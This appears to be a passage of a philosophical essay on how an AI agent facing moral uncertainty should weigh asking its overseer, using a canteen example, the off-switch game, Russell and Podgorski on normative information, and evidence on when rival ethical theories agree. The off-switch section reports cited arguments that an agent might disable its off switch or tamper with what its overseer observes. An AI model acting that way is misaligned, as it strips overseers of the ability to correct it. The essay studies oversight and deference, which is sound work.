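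All of this requires an estimate of the overseer's reliability, which is hard to obtain for moral questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of whether agents ask people for the facts that matter to a decision, avoids the problem by using decisions that a computer can solve exactly. The solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan. No such solver exists for questions like the moral standing of fish. MacAskill and colleagues suggest looking at how often past study has changed your moral views and how much those changes affected your decisions. They credit Tarsney with the objection that such changes may be signs of overconfidence. They accept that people often overreact to new moral arguments, but reply that self-interest and conformity also make people too slow to change their minds.

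### What asking costs

The agent should weigh the value of an answer against the burden of asking for it. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents built on large language models. At each turn, the agent considers several questions, simulates the possible replies and estimates how much each question would improve its final choice. It then subtracts a fixed penalty from each estimate. If any result is positive, the agent asks the question with the highest one, and otherwise it acts.

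Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One of those alternatives kept asking until the agent's confidence passed a threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. In one test, a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, so the same confidence should not have led to the same decision about asking. The results give some support for using the calculation in practice, but every task had a recorded correct answer, so they do not show that a model can estimate the value of a moral answer.

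A fixed penalty per question also doesn't account for differences between questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties for questions that are hard to read and for questions that the agent could have avoided. But making a moral question easier to read can make the answer worse. The canteen manager can answer "Fish or plants?" in seconds. A summary of the arguments about fish suffering might make her answer more reliable, but it would take her much longer to read.

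Asking the manager is easier to justify if she has to answer only once. If one answer from a manager who is right 90 per cent of the time settles the same choice every Wednesday for a year, asking her is worth about 50 points instead of 1. But if her answer is wrong, the agent will repeat the mistake every Wednesday. The total time the agent would need from her depends on how many different questions it raises.

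Waiting for an answer can do more harm than the interruption itself. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) weighs the information gained by pausing for clarification against the interruption and the wait, and cites earlier experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their tasks. Suppose the supplier stops taking orders at noon. If the agent is still waiting then, the canteen gets no lunch, which scores 0 on both views, so waiting risks losing the 5 points that the plants would have earned. For a manager who is right 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of missing the deadline is below one in six. If the supplier allows changes until noon, waiting risks almost nothing, because the agent can order the plants first and switch to the fish if the manager chooses it in time.

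The wording of a question can make the answer less reliable. Suppose the manager would be right 95 per cent of the time if she thought the question through, but in one case in five she gives whatever answer the wording suggests. If the wording is equally likely to suggest the right answer and the wrong one, her reliability is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. This is just below the level at which her answer could change the order, so asking her has no value, even though she is a very good judge and the effect of the wording is fairly modest.

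The form of the question also matters. Dong and colleagues let the agent ask only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, to keep their calculation manageable. A manager who can answer only "all suffering counts" or "only humans count" cannot say that fish count for a little, or that the canteen should buy something else.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a formal model of when a machine benefits from leaving a decision to a human. A robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it does not know for certain. It has three moves:

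- It can take the action without allowing the human to stop it, for a payoff of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. If she always chooses correctly, she allows the action when it would help her and stops it when it would not, so waiting is never worse than the other two moves. It is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as exactly analogous to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative.

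The canteen example fits the model if ordering the fish is the proposed action and ordering the plants replaces switching off. Relative to the plants, the fish is worth 5 with probability 0.75 and −95 with probability 0.25. Its expected value is −20, so an agent that had to decide alone would order the plants. With a perfect overseer, waiting is worth 0.75 × 5 = 3.75. With an overseer who is right 90 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 5 − 0.25 × 0.1 × 95 = 1.0. Both values are the same as before.

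But with an overseer who is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3 − 4.75 = −1.75, whereas the earlier calculation gave 0. The values differ because the human's choice in the off-switch game is final. An agent that only asks for advice can ignore a weak answer and lose only the effort of asking. An agent that hands over the decision must order the fish if the overseer says so, even though it still expects the plants to be better, so it needs a reliable overseer.

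Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, and E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on how good the action is. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is better when the first term is larger, so a more uncertain robot can benefit from waiting for a less reliable human. A robot that is certain of U should wait only if she never makes a mistake.

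The paper illustrates the condition with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler could not tell whether it was driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making an agent as uncertain as possible so that it always prefers to wait. They argue that such an agent would be ineffective, because it would know too little about what people want to propose anything useful. In their simulations, the loss grew with the number of actions available to the robot. They recommend that designers represent the agent's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

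Later work has relaxed some of the model's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when the human is only partly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

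*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops another assumption, that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly (a payoff of −1), while new code on the old system crashes the computer (−5). Matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, and the average payoff is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

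Selective asking does better here because old code can do little damage, so the assistant need only ask when it has new code. Garber and colleagues also prove that a machine that can tell the human everything it has observed can leave the whole decision to her. This favours deferral in the canteen, where the agent could show the manager its table. However, both the original game and theirs ignore the demand on the human's attention. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) sets up a game in which each side has private information and the machine chooses whether to defer. Garber and colleagues cite theoretical work in which an AI that shares the human's goals can still have reason to tamper with what she observes, so an agent that controls what she sees may not be a neutral adviser.

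### Deferring to knowledge and deferring to authority

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a cooperative agent has an incentive to defer because it is uncertain what the human wants and assumes she is good at choosing it. If the agent becomes certain, or decides that her judgement is poor, the incentive can disappear. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. A canteen agent that had read far more ethics than the manager would be in a similar position.

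An employee who thinks little of her manager's views on fish would normally still ask before changing the menu, because the manager decides the menu. This is deference to authority, which the value of information does not measure. The manager may have authority because the company gave her the job, because she will answer for the result, or because the diners have accepted her as the decision-maker. None of these reasons requires her to know more about ethics than the agent does.

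The two kinds of deference can lead the agent to different people. If it needs knowledge, it should consult whoever is most reliable on the moral standing of fish, who may be a philosopher with no connection to the canteen. If it needs authority, it has to ask the manager. The agent can weigh a philosopher's answer against its other evidence and still order the plants. But if the manager has the authority to choose the fish and does so, the agent should order the fish or openly decline, and should not quietly substitute the plants because its credence is still 0.077.

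The off-switch game can hide this difference because U is the action's value to the human, and she is usually the best judge of what she wants. If the canteen agent's job is to carry out the manager's moral views, its 0.25 can stand for the chance that she thinks all suffering counts. Her answer is then almost always right, and asking is worth nearly the full 3.75. But if the 0.25 is the agent's credence that fish suffering really matters, she may well be wrong. A designer has to decide which of these the 0.25 means before entering a figure for her reliability.

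A designer could try to account for authority by penalising the agent whenever it decides something without permission. A penalty above 1.75 would make it leave the decision to the manager who is right 80 per cent of the time. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine's incentive to ask comes from the rewards it learns from and does not depend on uncertainty about human values. But high enough stakes can outweigh any finite penalty. If the stakes were a hundred times higher, the agent would again override the manager, even though her authority over the menu might be no weaker. A fixed rule that certain decisions belong to her would avoid this, but the agent would have to accept some orders that it expects to be worse.

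Authority has the practical advantage that the manager can exercise it in advance. She cannot judge a dish she has never considered, but she can authorise the agent to choose freely among orders below a certain price, or tell it never to buy fish without asking. Where she has let the agent choose, only the value of her knowledge can justify interrupting her.

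## Do the rival theories themselves favour asking?

The canteen agent can ask the manager, so asking can have its own row in the verdict table, alongside the fish and the plants. Russell shows that two rival theories can both count against asking, even when asking is free and the answer is certain to be correct. This is surprising, because an agent that learns which theory is true can then act on it.

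### Rita and the oracle

Russell's example concerns a dispute about risk. On standard expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Some decision theorists hold that it can be rational to give the worse outcomes extra weight. In the example, Rita thinks each side has a 50 per cent chance of being right. She owns a sticker worth 32 to her. She can keep it, or trade it for a coin toss that wins her a mug worth 96 on heads and nothing on tails.

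The standard theory values the gamble at 48. The risk-averse theory in the example starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. It values the gamble at 0 + (1/2)² × 96 = 24, so on that theory Rita should pass.

Before deciding, Rita can consult an oracle that knows which theory is correct. She will gamble if the answer is the standard theory and pass if it is the risk-averse one. Before she hears the answer, she therefore has a 1/4 chance of 96, a 1/4 chance of nothing and a 1/2 chance of 32. The standard theory values consulting the oracle at 24 + 16 = 40. The risk-averse theory values it at 0 + (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22.

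| Option | Standard theory (0.5) | Risk-averse theory (0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Consult the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Both theories rank consulting the oracle below gambling. According to Russell, this is because consulting it amounts to a lottery between gambling and passing, and neither theory can rank such a lottery above both options.

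Any rule that follows the theories when they all agree must therefore rank gambling above the oracle. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, the Borda rule and following the most credible theory are all such rules, so Rita would never consult the oracle under any of them. If she also has some credence in the averaging rule itself, the result is the same, because that rule's score then appears on both sides of the equation, and solving for it gives 31 again.

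The theorem that free information never harms someone who maximises expected utility applies only to people who are certain to keep maximising it after they get the information. Rita may learn that she should stop, so her case doesn't contradict the theorem.

### Counting each theory only where it is true

One response is that normative information (information about what one ought to do), including moral information, is not always worth having. Russell first explores the alternative, that the table scores the oracle wrongly. The risk-averse theory's score of 22 covers the case in which the standard theory is true and Rita gambles. The risk-averse theory is false in that case, so it is unclear why its assessment should count.

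His repair counts each theory's assessment only for the case in which that theory is true. If the standard theory is true, the oracle leads Rita to gamble, which that theory values at 48. If the risk-averse theory is true, she passes, which that theory values at 32. The oracle's score is the average, 40, against 36 for gambling and 32 for passing, so she should ask. In the notation used earlier:

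ECC(a) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a | Tᵢ is true)

Russell calls this expected conditional choiceworthiness. The scores for gambling and passing stay the same, because their results do not depend on which theory is true. Asking a free and infallible oracle can never score below another option, since its score combines the best score available under each theory.

The canteen table has the same structure. Russell does not discuss this case, and the figures, adapted from MichaelA, are only illustrative. Suppose the manager is always right and the agent orders accordingly. The agent's credence in the all-suffering view is 0.25, so it expects a 0.75 chance that she will allow the fish. The expected score for asking is then 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × (−90) = −66.25 on the all-suffering view, and 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.75 on the humans-only view.

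| Option | All suffering counts (0.25) | Only humans count (0.75) | Plain weighted sum | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | −90 | 10 | −15 | −15 |
| Plants | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask the manager | −66.25 | 8.75 | −10 | 8.75 |

The plain sum implies that the agent should order the plants without asking. But nearly all of the −66.25 comes from cases where the manager correctly says that only humans count, so the suffering it counts has no moral weight. The repaired score uses 5 from the all-suffering view and 10 from the humans-only view, which gives 8.75, the same as the ordinary value-of-information calculation for a perfect answer. That calculation avoids the problem because it updates the credences on each answer before scoring the dishes.

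In the canteen case, unlike Rita's, neither dish beats asking on both views. Asking comes second on each view, behind a different dish, so it still fails the disagreement test.

### Podgorski's angel

Russell acknowledges that Podgorski proposed essentially the same repair in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, after considering a stranger case. An angel who knows what is good and never lies brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She hears a squeal and realises that the box holds either an azzip or a buzzip, both imaginary creatures. She has equal credence in two theories. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth 1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2, and on theory B the values are swapped.

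Heloise thinks the two creatures are equally likely, so on each theory opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Leaving it shut has a value of 0, so on both theories she should leave it shut, even though she knows the present is good. These figures would be the same if a devil had brought the box and truthfully promised something very bad.

The figures leave out a connection between her two uncertainties. If theory A is true, the angel's box must contain an azzip, and if theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip. Scoring the boxes under each theory, assuming that theory is true, gives 1 for the angel's box and −2 for the devil's.

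Podgorski argues that this kind of dependence arises with people as well as angels. If a wise friend spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she judges worthiest, where you expect to find her depends on which cause you think is worthiest. An AI agent with a manager whose moral judgement it trusts is in the same position. Its forecast of her answer depends on its credences in the moral theories, so it cannot score the option of asking her properly if it treats the two as unrelated.

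He also shows that the repair works with other decision rules. An agent can work out each theory's ranking on the supposition that the theory is true, then follow its most credible theory or use a voting rule. If the canteen agent does this, asking an infallible manager passes the disagreement test, since asking ties for first place with the plants on the all-suffering view and with the fish on the humans-only view. The two views no longer agree when the manager can be wrong. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, asking scores 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−90) = −4.5 on the all-suffering view, well below the plants. It scores 9.5 on the humans-only view and still has the highest weighted total, 6.0, but only because the agent has weighed one theory against the other.

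### A rule that stands above the theories

The agent therefore cannot justify asking on the grounds that all its theories favour it. On their ordinary scores, the theories may agree that it should not ask. On the repaired scores, they generally agree that it should ask only if the overseer is infallible and using her time carries no penalty. The agent's designer has to add a rule for combining the theories.

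Russell does not think such a rule is neutral between rival theories. Both of Rita's theories imply that she should not consult the oracle, so if she should consult it, both are wrong about what she ought to do, and a third theory is right.

Russell shows that expected utility theory covers moral uncertainty. Suppose Rita is offered a bet that gains her 10 points if the risk-averse theory is correct and loses her 2 if the standard theory is correct. On the standard theory, the bet is worth 4 and she should take it. A defender of the original theories might reply that they were never meant to cover moral uncertainty, but this is more persuasive for the all-suffering view, which concerns how much suffering matters and need not include any account of choosing under uncertainty. In that case, the view doesn't settle whether to ask, and the agent still needs a rule from somewhere else.

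Russell proves that requiring this rule to make asking worthwhile is equivalent to requiring it to satisfy a dominance principle: if one option is at least as good as another on every theory, each judged on the supposition that it is true, then the first is at least as good overall, and it is strictly better overall if some theory ranks it higher. Every theory in which the agent has credence must therefore have some influence, at least as a tie-breaker. This excludes the rule of following the most credible theory, even in repaired form, because that theory may be indifferent between two options when the others are not. Many rules remain, including cautious ones that give extra weight to whichever theory rates an option worst.

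A human is more likely to offer a partial answer, such as that fish count for something. Russell finds that if partial answers must also always be worth having, the overall score has to be a sum of separate scores, one for each theory. This excludes the cautious rules and those that use some theories only to break ties. The theories do not need to share a scale, because each score only has to preserve its theory's ranking. The designer still has to decide how much a gain on one theory counts against a loss on another, and in the canteen that decision can change the order.

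Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests a way to get a common scale. The agent fills each cell with how much it would want the option if the theory were true, counting its own interests as well as morality. Makins does not discuss asking. He aims to include theories that assign no numbers, avoid intertheoretic comparisons and stop a theory with enormous stakes from dominating the result. The proposal assumes an agent with desires of its own, so somebody would have to decide whose desires to use for the canteen agent.

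### Can the agent do without moral credences?

Externalists, who hold that what you ought to do does not depend on your moral uncertainty, cannot adopt Podgorski's repair as it stands. He considers a version for them that conditions only on the true theory, and argues against it with another case about consulting an oracle. Huck is nearly certain that property rights are inviolable. His friend Tom is a hedonistic utilitarian and, in the example, Tom is right. They could settle their disagreement by stealing a neighbour's book that they believe contains the moral truth. Tom will be pleased if the book supports his view, but if it does not, he will go on a rampage that distresses the whole town.

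Huck believes the theft is probably very wrong and will probably cause a great deal of suffering. But if hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the book will almost certainly suit Tom, and the only effect will be some pleasure. The externalist version therefore tells Huck to steal the book. Podgorski objects that no decent motive could lead Huck to do so, given what he believes.

In *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, Robinson replies on the externalists' behalf, though she does not argue that they are right overall. She thinks Heloise's table omits a fact. Heloise is certain that the angel is trustworthy, so she can conclude that opening the box is worth 1 without considering theories or creatures. Robinson compares this to being offered a pie by a friend who gives you pies you like 90 per cent of the time. If a good pie is worth 1 and a prank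 pie −2, accepting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7. You can work this out without knowing which of the bakery's two pies is the prank.

An externalist could justify asking an infallible manager in the same way, because she will choose the better dish whichever view is true. Asking a fallible manager is harder to justify. If she is right 90 per cent of the time and the agent follows her answer, asking is 4.5 points better than ordering the plants on the view that only humans count, but 9.5 points worse on the view that all suffering counts. The externalist would have to say that whether to ask depends on which view is true, which the agent does not know.

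### When moral information conflicts with factual information

Russell's repair has an awkward consequence. If an agent always values learning which theory is correct and has any credence in a risk-averse theory, it must sometimes refuse to learn a fact, even when doing so would take no time or resources.

His example is Rico, who is also unsure which theory of risk is correct. He can pass and receive 23, or take a bet whose payout depends on two fair coin tosses and on which theory is true:

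| Coin tosses | Payout if the standard theory is true | Payout if the risk-averse theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 23 | 96 |
| Heads, tails | 23 | 0 |
| Tails, then either | 23 | 32 |

If the standard theory is true, the bet and passing are tied at 23. The risk-averse theory values the bet at (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22, which breaks the tie in favour of passing.

Now suppose Rico can see the first toss before he decides. On the risk-averse theory, the bet is then worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24 if the toss is heads and 32 if it is tails. Both figures are above 23, and the standard theory remains indifferent, so he would take the bet either way. Looking therefore leads to the same result as taking the bet at the start, which is worse than passing, so Rico should pass without looking.

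Risk-averse theories sometimes recommend avoiding facts. A new fact can mislead someone into a choice that turns out worse, and a risk-averse person may not think the likely gains make up for that risk. A rule that combines several theories can then recommend avoiding facts too, even if it uses the risk-averse theory only to break ties.

Russell considers three responses. The first is to give up the principle that moral information is always worth having. The second is to keep the principle and accept that the agent should sometimes avoid facts. The third is to take the conflict as support for theories that permit people to avoid information. He says he does not know which is right.

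As described so far, the canteen agent avoids this conflict. Its two views disagree about what has value, and Russell notes that his argument allows an agent to value both facts and answers to questions about what has value. The agent can therefore consult both the manager and a fisheries expert without inconsistency. The conflict could return if a designer added a theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which many people would consider a sensible precaution.

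### Uncertainty about the rule itself

If the agent needs a rule above its theories, it can also be unsure which rule is correct. It would then seem to need another rule for choosing among rules, and so on without end. Critics such as Weatherson use this regress to object to the whole project.

Russell denies that the series has to continue. He holds that what the agent should do depends on the rule that is actually correct, applied to all the theories the agent considers possible, with no further averaging over candidate rules. Finding out which rule is correct can still be worthwhile, since that is also normative information. He concedes that this brings him closer to the externalists. It also means that an agent may be unable to tell what it should do, and he thinks humans are often in the same position.

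Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, is more cautious about the value of such information. Someone might learn that a pessimistic decision theory is true, and that every option is therefore worse than it seemed, while the best option stays the same. Harris identifies a condition under which every decision theory would recommend accepting free information, and holds that information about how to decide does not always meet it.

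Harris answers the regress by pointing out that every decision is forced, because one must either act now or continue to deliberate, and continuing is also a choice. Harris's advice is "when forced, do your best". An AI agent with a noon deadline could follow it by using the best rule it has found by then, even if it cannot show that the rule is correct.

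## How often do rival theories recommend the same action?

The canteen agent needs a rule for combining its theories only if they recommend different actions. If they disagree about one order in a hundred, the agent can use the disagreement test to settle nearly all of its moral questions without the manager, but if they disagree about half, delegating the orders will save her little work. The evidence on how often theories disagree comes mostly from committees, a survey of experts and comparisons of charities, and none of it is a count of disagreements in ordinary decisions.

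### Agreement in committees and courts

In 1974 the US Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to recommend rules for experiments on people. The ethicist Albert Jonsen was one of its eleven members, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin was a consultant. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they report that the members largely agreed about which kinds of research were acceptable but gave different and sometimes incompatible reasons.

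This account comes from two people who were present, and they give no count of agreements and disagreements. They also had a thesis to support, since their book defends reasoning from case to case over deriving answers from principles. The commissioners had talked for years and had to publish recommendations, so some of their agreement may have been compromise. The commissioners also eventually agreed on three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), but these are broad enough for both a utilitarian and a Kantian to accept.

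Another difficulty is that people can agree about a case even when their theories conflict. A commissioner with Kantian sympathies may have judged the case first and found the Kantian reason afterwards, in which case her vote is poor evidence of what Kant's theory implies. An AI agent that fills in a verdict table has to derive each verdict from the theory, so it could find more conflict than the commissioners did.

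In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a name to agreement on a result among people who hold different theories. For instance, people can agree that the law should protect endangered species while disagreeing about why species matter. Sunstein argues that courts rely on such agreements because judges who will never share a theory of free speech or equality still have to decide cases together. His examples show that such agreement is possible and why a divided group would want it, but they don't show how often people can reach it. He also accepts that people can agree on an unjust result.

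### Parfit's convergence argument

Derek Parfit made a claim about the theories themselves. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argues that the best versions of three of them coincide:

- Kantian ethics, in Parfit's revised version, tells everyone to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
- Contractualism forbids whatever is ruled out by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.
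- Rule consequentialism tells people to follow the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.

Parfit's argument starts from the Kantian formula. He holds that everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best, even someone who would lose by them, because that person would have a strong enough impartial reason to accept the loss. He also holds that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will. The Kantian formula therefore picks out the rule consequentialist's principles, and he argues that nobody could reasonably reject them. He compares the three schools to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

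If someone asked to make a large sacrifice could rationally refuse and will some other principle instead, the Kantian and the rule consequentialist disagree from the start. Some critics have raised this objection, and others object that Parfit's revisions removed much of what made the theories different.

Even if Parfit is right, his result is less useful to the canteen agent than it may seem. His three theories do not include act utilitarianism, which assesses each act by its own consequences and is the form of utilitarianism an agent is most likely to have in its table. They also do not settle whose interests count. Two rule consequentialists can accept the same formula and still order different lunches because one cares only about humans and the other cares about all suffering.

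### A survey on climate policy

The most detailed numbers come from *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023). Nesje, Drupp and colleagues asked philosophers who had published on discounting what long-run discount rate governments should use, and compared their answers with those from an identical survey of economists. A difference of one percentage point can matter a lot. Lowering the rate from 3 to 2 per cent raised New York State's estimate of the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125.

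| | Philosophers | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Experts identified | 46 | 627 |
| Replied | 29 | 197 |
| Gave any numerical answer | 15 | 185 |
| Median recommended rate | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Mean recommended rate | 2.27% | 2.27% |

Ten of the 11 philosophers who gave a range of acceptable rates included 2 per cent in it, as did 77 per cent of the economists. The two groups disagreed more about the reasons. On average, the philosophers thought that moral considerations, such as justice towards future generations, should have 78.5 per cent of the weight in setting the rate, and that facts such as market interest rates should have the rest. The economists' average for moral considerations was 61.5 per cent.

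Both groups also gave values for the parts of a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The median philosopher set δ at 0.075 per cent and η at 1.25, and the median economist set them at 0.5 per cent and 1. The philosophers' lower δ gives future people more weight, but their higher η gives them less, as long as they are richer than we are. When Nesje and colleagues put each pair of values into an economic model of the climate, the two differences nearly cancelled out. The damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 came to $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists', and with both the best policy limited warming to about 1.4°C by the end of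 the century.

This agreement is striking, but it is between the medians of two groups, and no philosopher in the survey held the median combination of values. When the model was run separately for each of the ten philosophers who gave both values, six of the recommended policies kept warming below 2°C in 2100 and four did not. An agent that averaged the columns of its verdict table in this way could report agreement even when four columns in ten contained a different recommendation.

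The choice of median also affected the result more than the discipline did. Taking the median of the policies instead of the median of the values lowers the damage per ton to $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists. The groups still roughly agree, but these figures are little more than half as high as those based on the median values.

The survey has several other limitations. Nearly half of the philosophers who replied gave no numbers, and many were unhappy with reducing the question to a few parameters. Some wanted to start from rights and duties, and one proposed replacing discount rates with an index of sustainability. The figures may therefore leave out the people whose theories fit the formula least well. Only 11 philosophers gave an answer on the rate, so finding no significant difference between them and the economists is weak evidence that there is none. The survey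 also compares professions rather than ethical theories, and either profession can include utilitarians.

### Choosing between charities

The theories disagree more clearly about whether a donor should save lives or improve them. *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022) compares three charities that work in low-income countries: the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets; StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy; and GiveDirectly, which gives people cash. It measures their benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

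The value of the nets depends on how bad death is, and the report considers three views. Deprivationism counts all the wellbeing the person would have had, so death is worst for the youngest. The time-relative interest account gives less weight to an infant's death, because the infant has few psychological connections to the adult they would become. Epicureanism holds that death is not bad for the person who dies.

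The first two views also require a neutral point, the level of life satisfaction at which living longer is neither good nor bad for someone. On the deprivationist view, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A person saved from malaria gains 50 years on average, at an expected life satisfaction of 4.95.
2. If the neutral point is 0, that is worth 4.95 × 50, or about 247 WELLBYs.
3. Saving a life costs about $3,000, so $1,000 buys about 83 WELLBYs.
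4. Less grief for families and higher incomes in later life add about 7, for a total of 90.

Therapy from StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 and GiveDirectly produced 8, on any view of death. The nets therefore come first if the neutral point is 0. But each one-point rise in the neutral point lowers the nets' total by nearly 17 WELLBYs, so therapy overtakes them at about 0.75. On the time-relative interest account, therapy is ahead even at 0. On the Epicurean view, the nets keep only their 7 WELLBYs for grief and income, and therapy is more than ten times as good.

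However, the theories agree when the choice is between therapy and cash, because neither charity's main benefit is preventing deaths. Whether the same theories agree can therefore depend on which options the donor is considering. Theories also tend to agree less often on the best option as the list grows. If two theories ranked options independently and at random, they would rank the same option first half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. Real theories do not rank options at random, and adding a well-chosen option can remove a conflict, as the bean stew did in the canteen. But a rate of agreement measured on pairs of options may not hold for a longer list.

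Where people place the neutral point depends partly on the question they are asked. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 with a mean of 2.82. In one British pilot, one group put the point at which life is no longer worth living at 1.26, while another put the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. If someone would live another 30 years at a satisfaction of 7, those years are worth 60 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 5 and 150 with a neutral point of 2.

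Dupret and Plant argue that surveys alone may not settle where the neutral point lies, because the answer could depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the natural neutral point is the middle of a happiness scale, but if it is life satisfaction, people may be entitled to decide for themselves where their neutral point lies.

The facts have also moved since 2022. Happier Lives Institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top* (2025), from the research organisation that produced both of these comparisons, puts StrongMinds at 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. It adds that the figure would rise to 90 if the cost of treating each person fell to $20, as StrongMinds expected. Keeping the nets at their 2022 values, deprivationists would get these results:

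| WELLBYs per $1,000 from therapy | Nets are better if the neutral point is below | Survey estimates that favour nets |
|---|---|---|
| 77 (2022 estimate) | 0.75 | 1 of 8 |
| 40 (2025 estimate) | 2.97 | 6 of 8 |
| 90 (if costs fall as expected) | never | 0 of 8 |

The estimates for the nets may have changed too, so the table is no guide to where to give. Other evaluators also differ over the institute's work. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* reports that Giving What We Can, which advises donors, decided not to adopt the institute's recommended charities for now, though it found the decision unusually difficult. The table does show that a moral disagreement can matter a great deal at one set of costs and not at all at another. At 90 WELLBYs for therapy, a deprivationist and an Epicurean would make the same donation despite disagreeing about death.

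### Choosing between causes

Donors who compare whole causes run into more of these disagreements. In a flowchart from *What you prioritise is mostly moral intuition* (JamesÖz, 2022), the answers to only two contested questions lead to causes as different as farm animal welfare and settling space. One such question is whether it is good to create happy people or only to make existing people happy. Someone who believes only the latter is good loses a major reason for protecting the distant future.

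Attitudes to risk can have the same effect. Work to prevent global catastrophes offers a small chance of an enormous benefit, so a donor who dislikes long odds will value it at less than its average benefit. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, has found that even slight risk aversion can change the ranking, generally in favour of global health and animal welfare. It also found that different ways of combining the same moral credences can direct money to different causes. The same problem arose with Julia's verdict and the canteen agent's fish.

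Some causes have support from several ethical views. JamesÖz cites MacAskill's case for clean energy, which can save people from air pollution, limit climate change and bring power to poorer countries. Someone who gives no weight to creating future people can also support work to prevent extinction, because a catastrophe this century would kill people alive now.

A commenter on the post objected to the word "mostly" in its title, because facts matter about as much. If people farmed very few chickens, donors would not make chicken welfare a priority, however much moral weight they gave a hen. This fits the charity figures. A moral disagreement changes the action only when the facts make the options close enough or the disputed consideration large enough.

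### Which decisions get studied

None of this evidence shows how often rival theories would disagree in an AI agent's own work, because people chose the cases for other reasons. Philosophers who compare two theories look for cases in which the theories conflict, such as the runaway train, where utilitarians and Kantians disagree. Both theories recommend returning a lost wallet, so that case would teach students very little about how they differ. Charity evaluators likewise spend their time on close comparisons rather than on choices with an obvious answer.

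Suppose the canteen agent makes 1,000 purchases a month and its theories disagree about 20 of them, a disagreement rate of 2 per cent. A philosopher looking for examples would take them from the 20, and a reader of the resulting paper might think that the theories disagree about most purchases. Now suppose the manager puts 900 of the uncontroversial purchases, such as salt and napkins, on a standing order. The agent handles the other 100, including all 20 disagreements, so its disagreement rate rises to 20 per cent, although neither the theories nor the purchases have changed.

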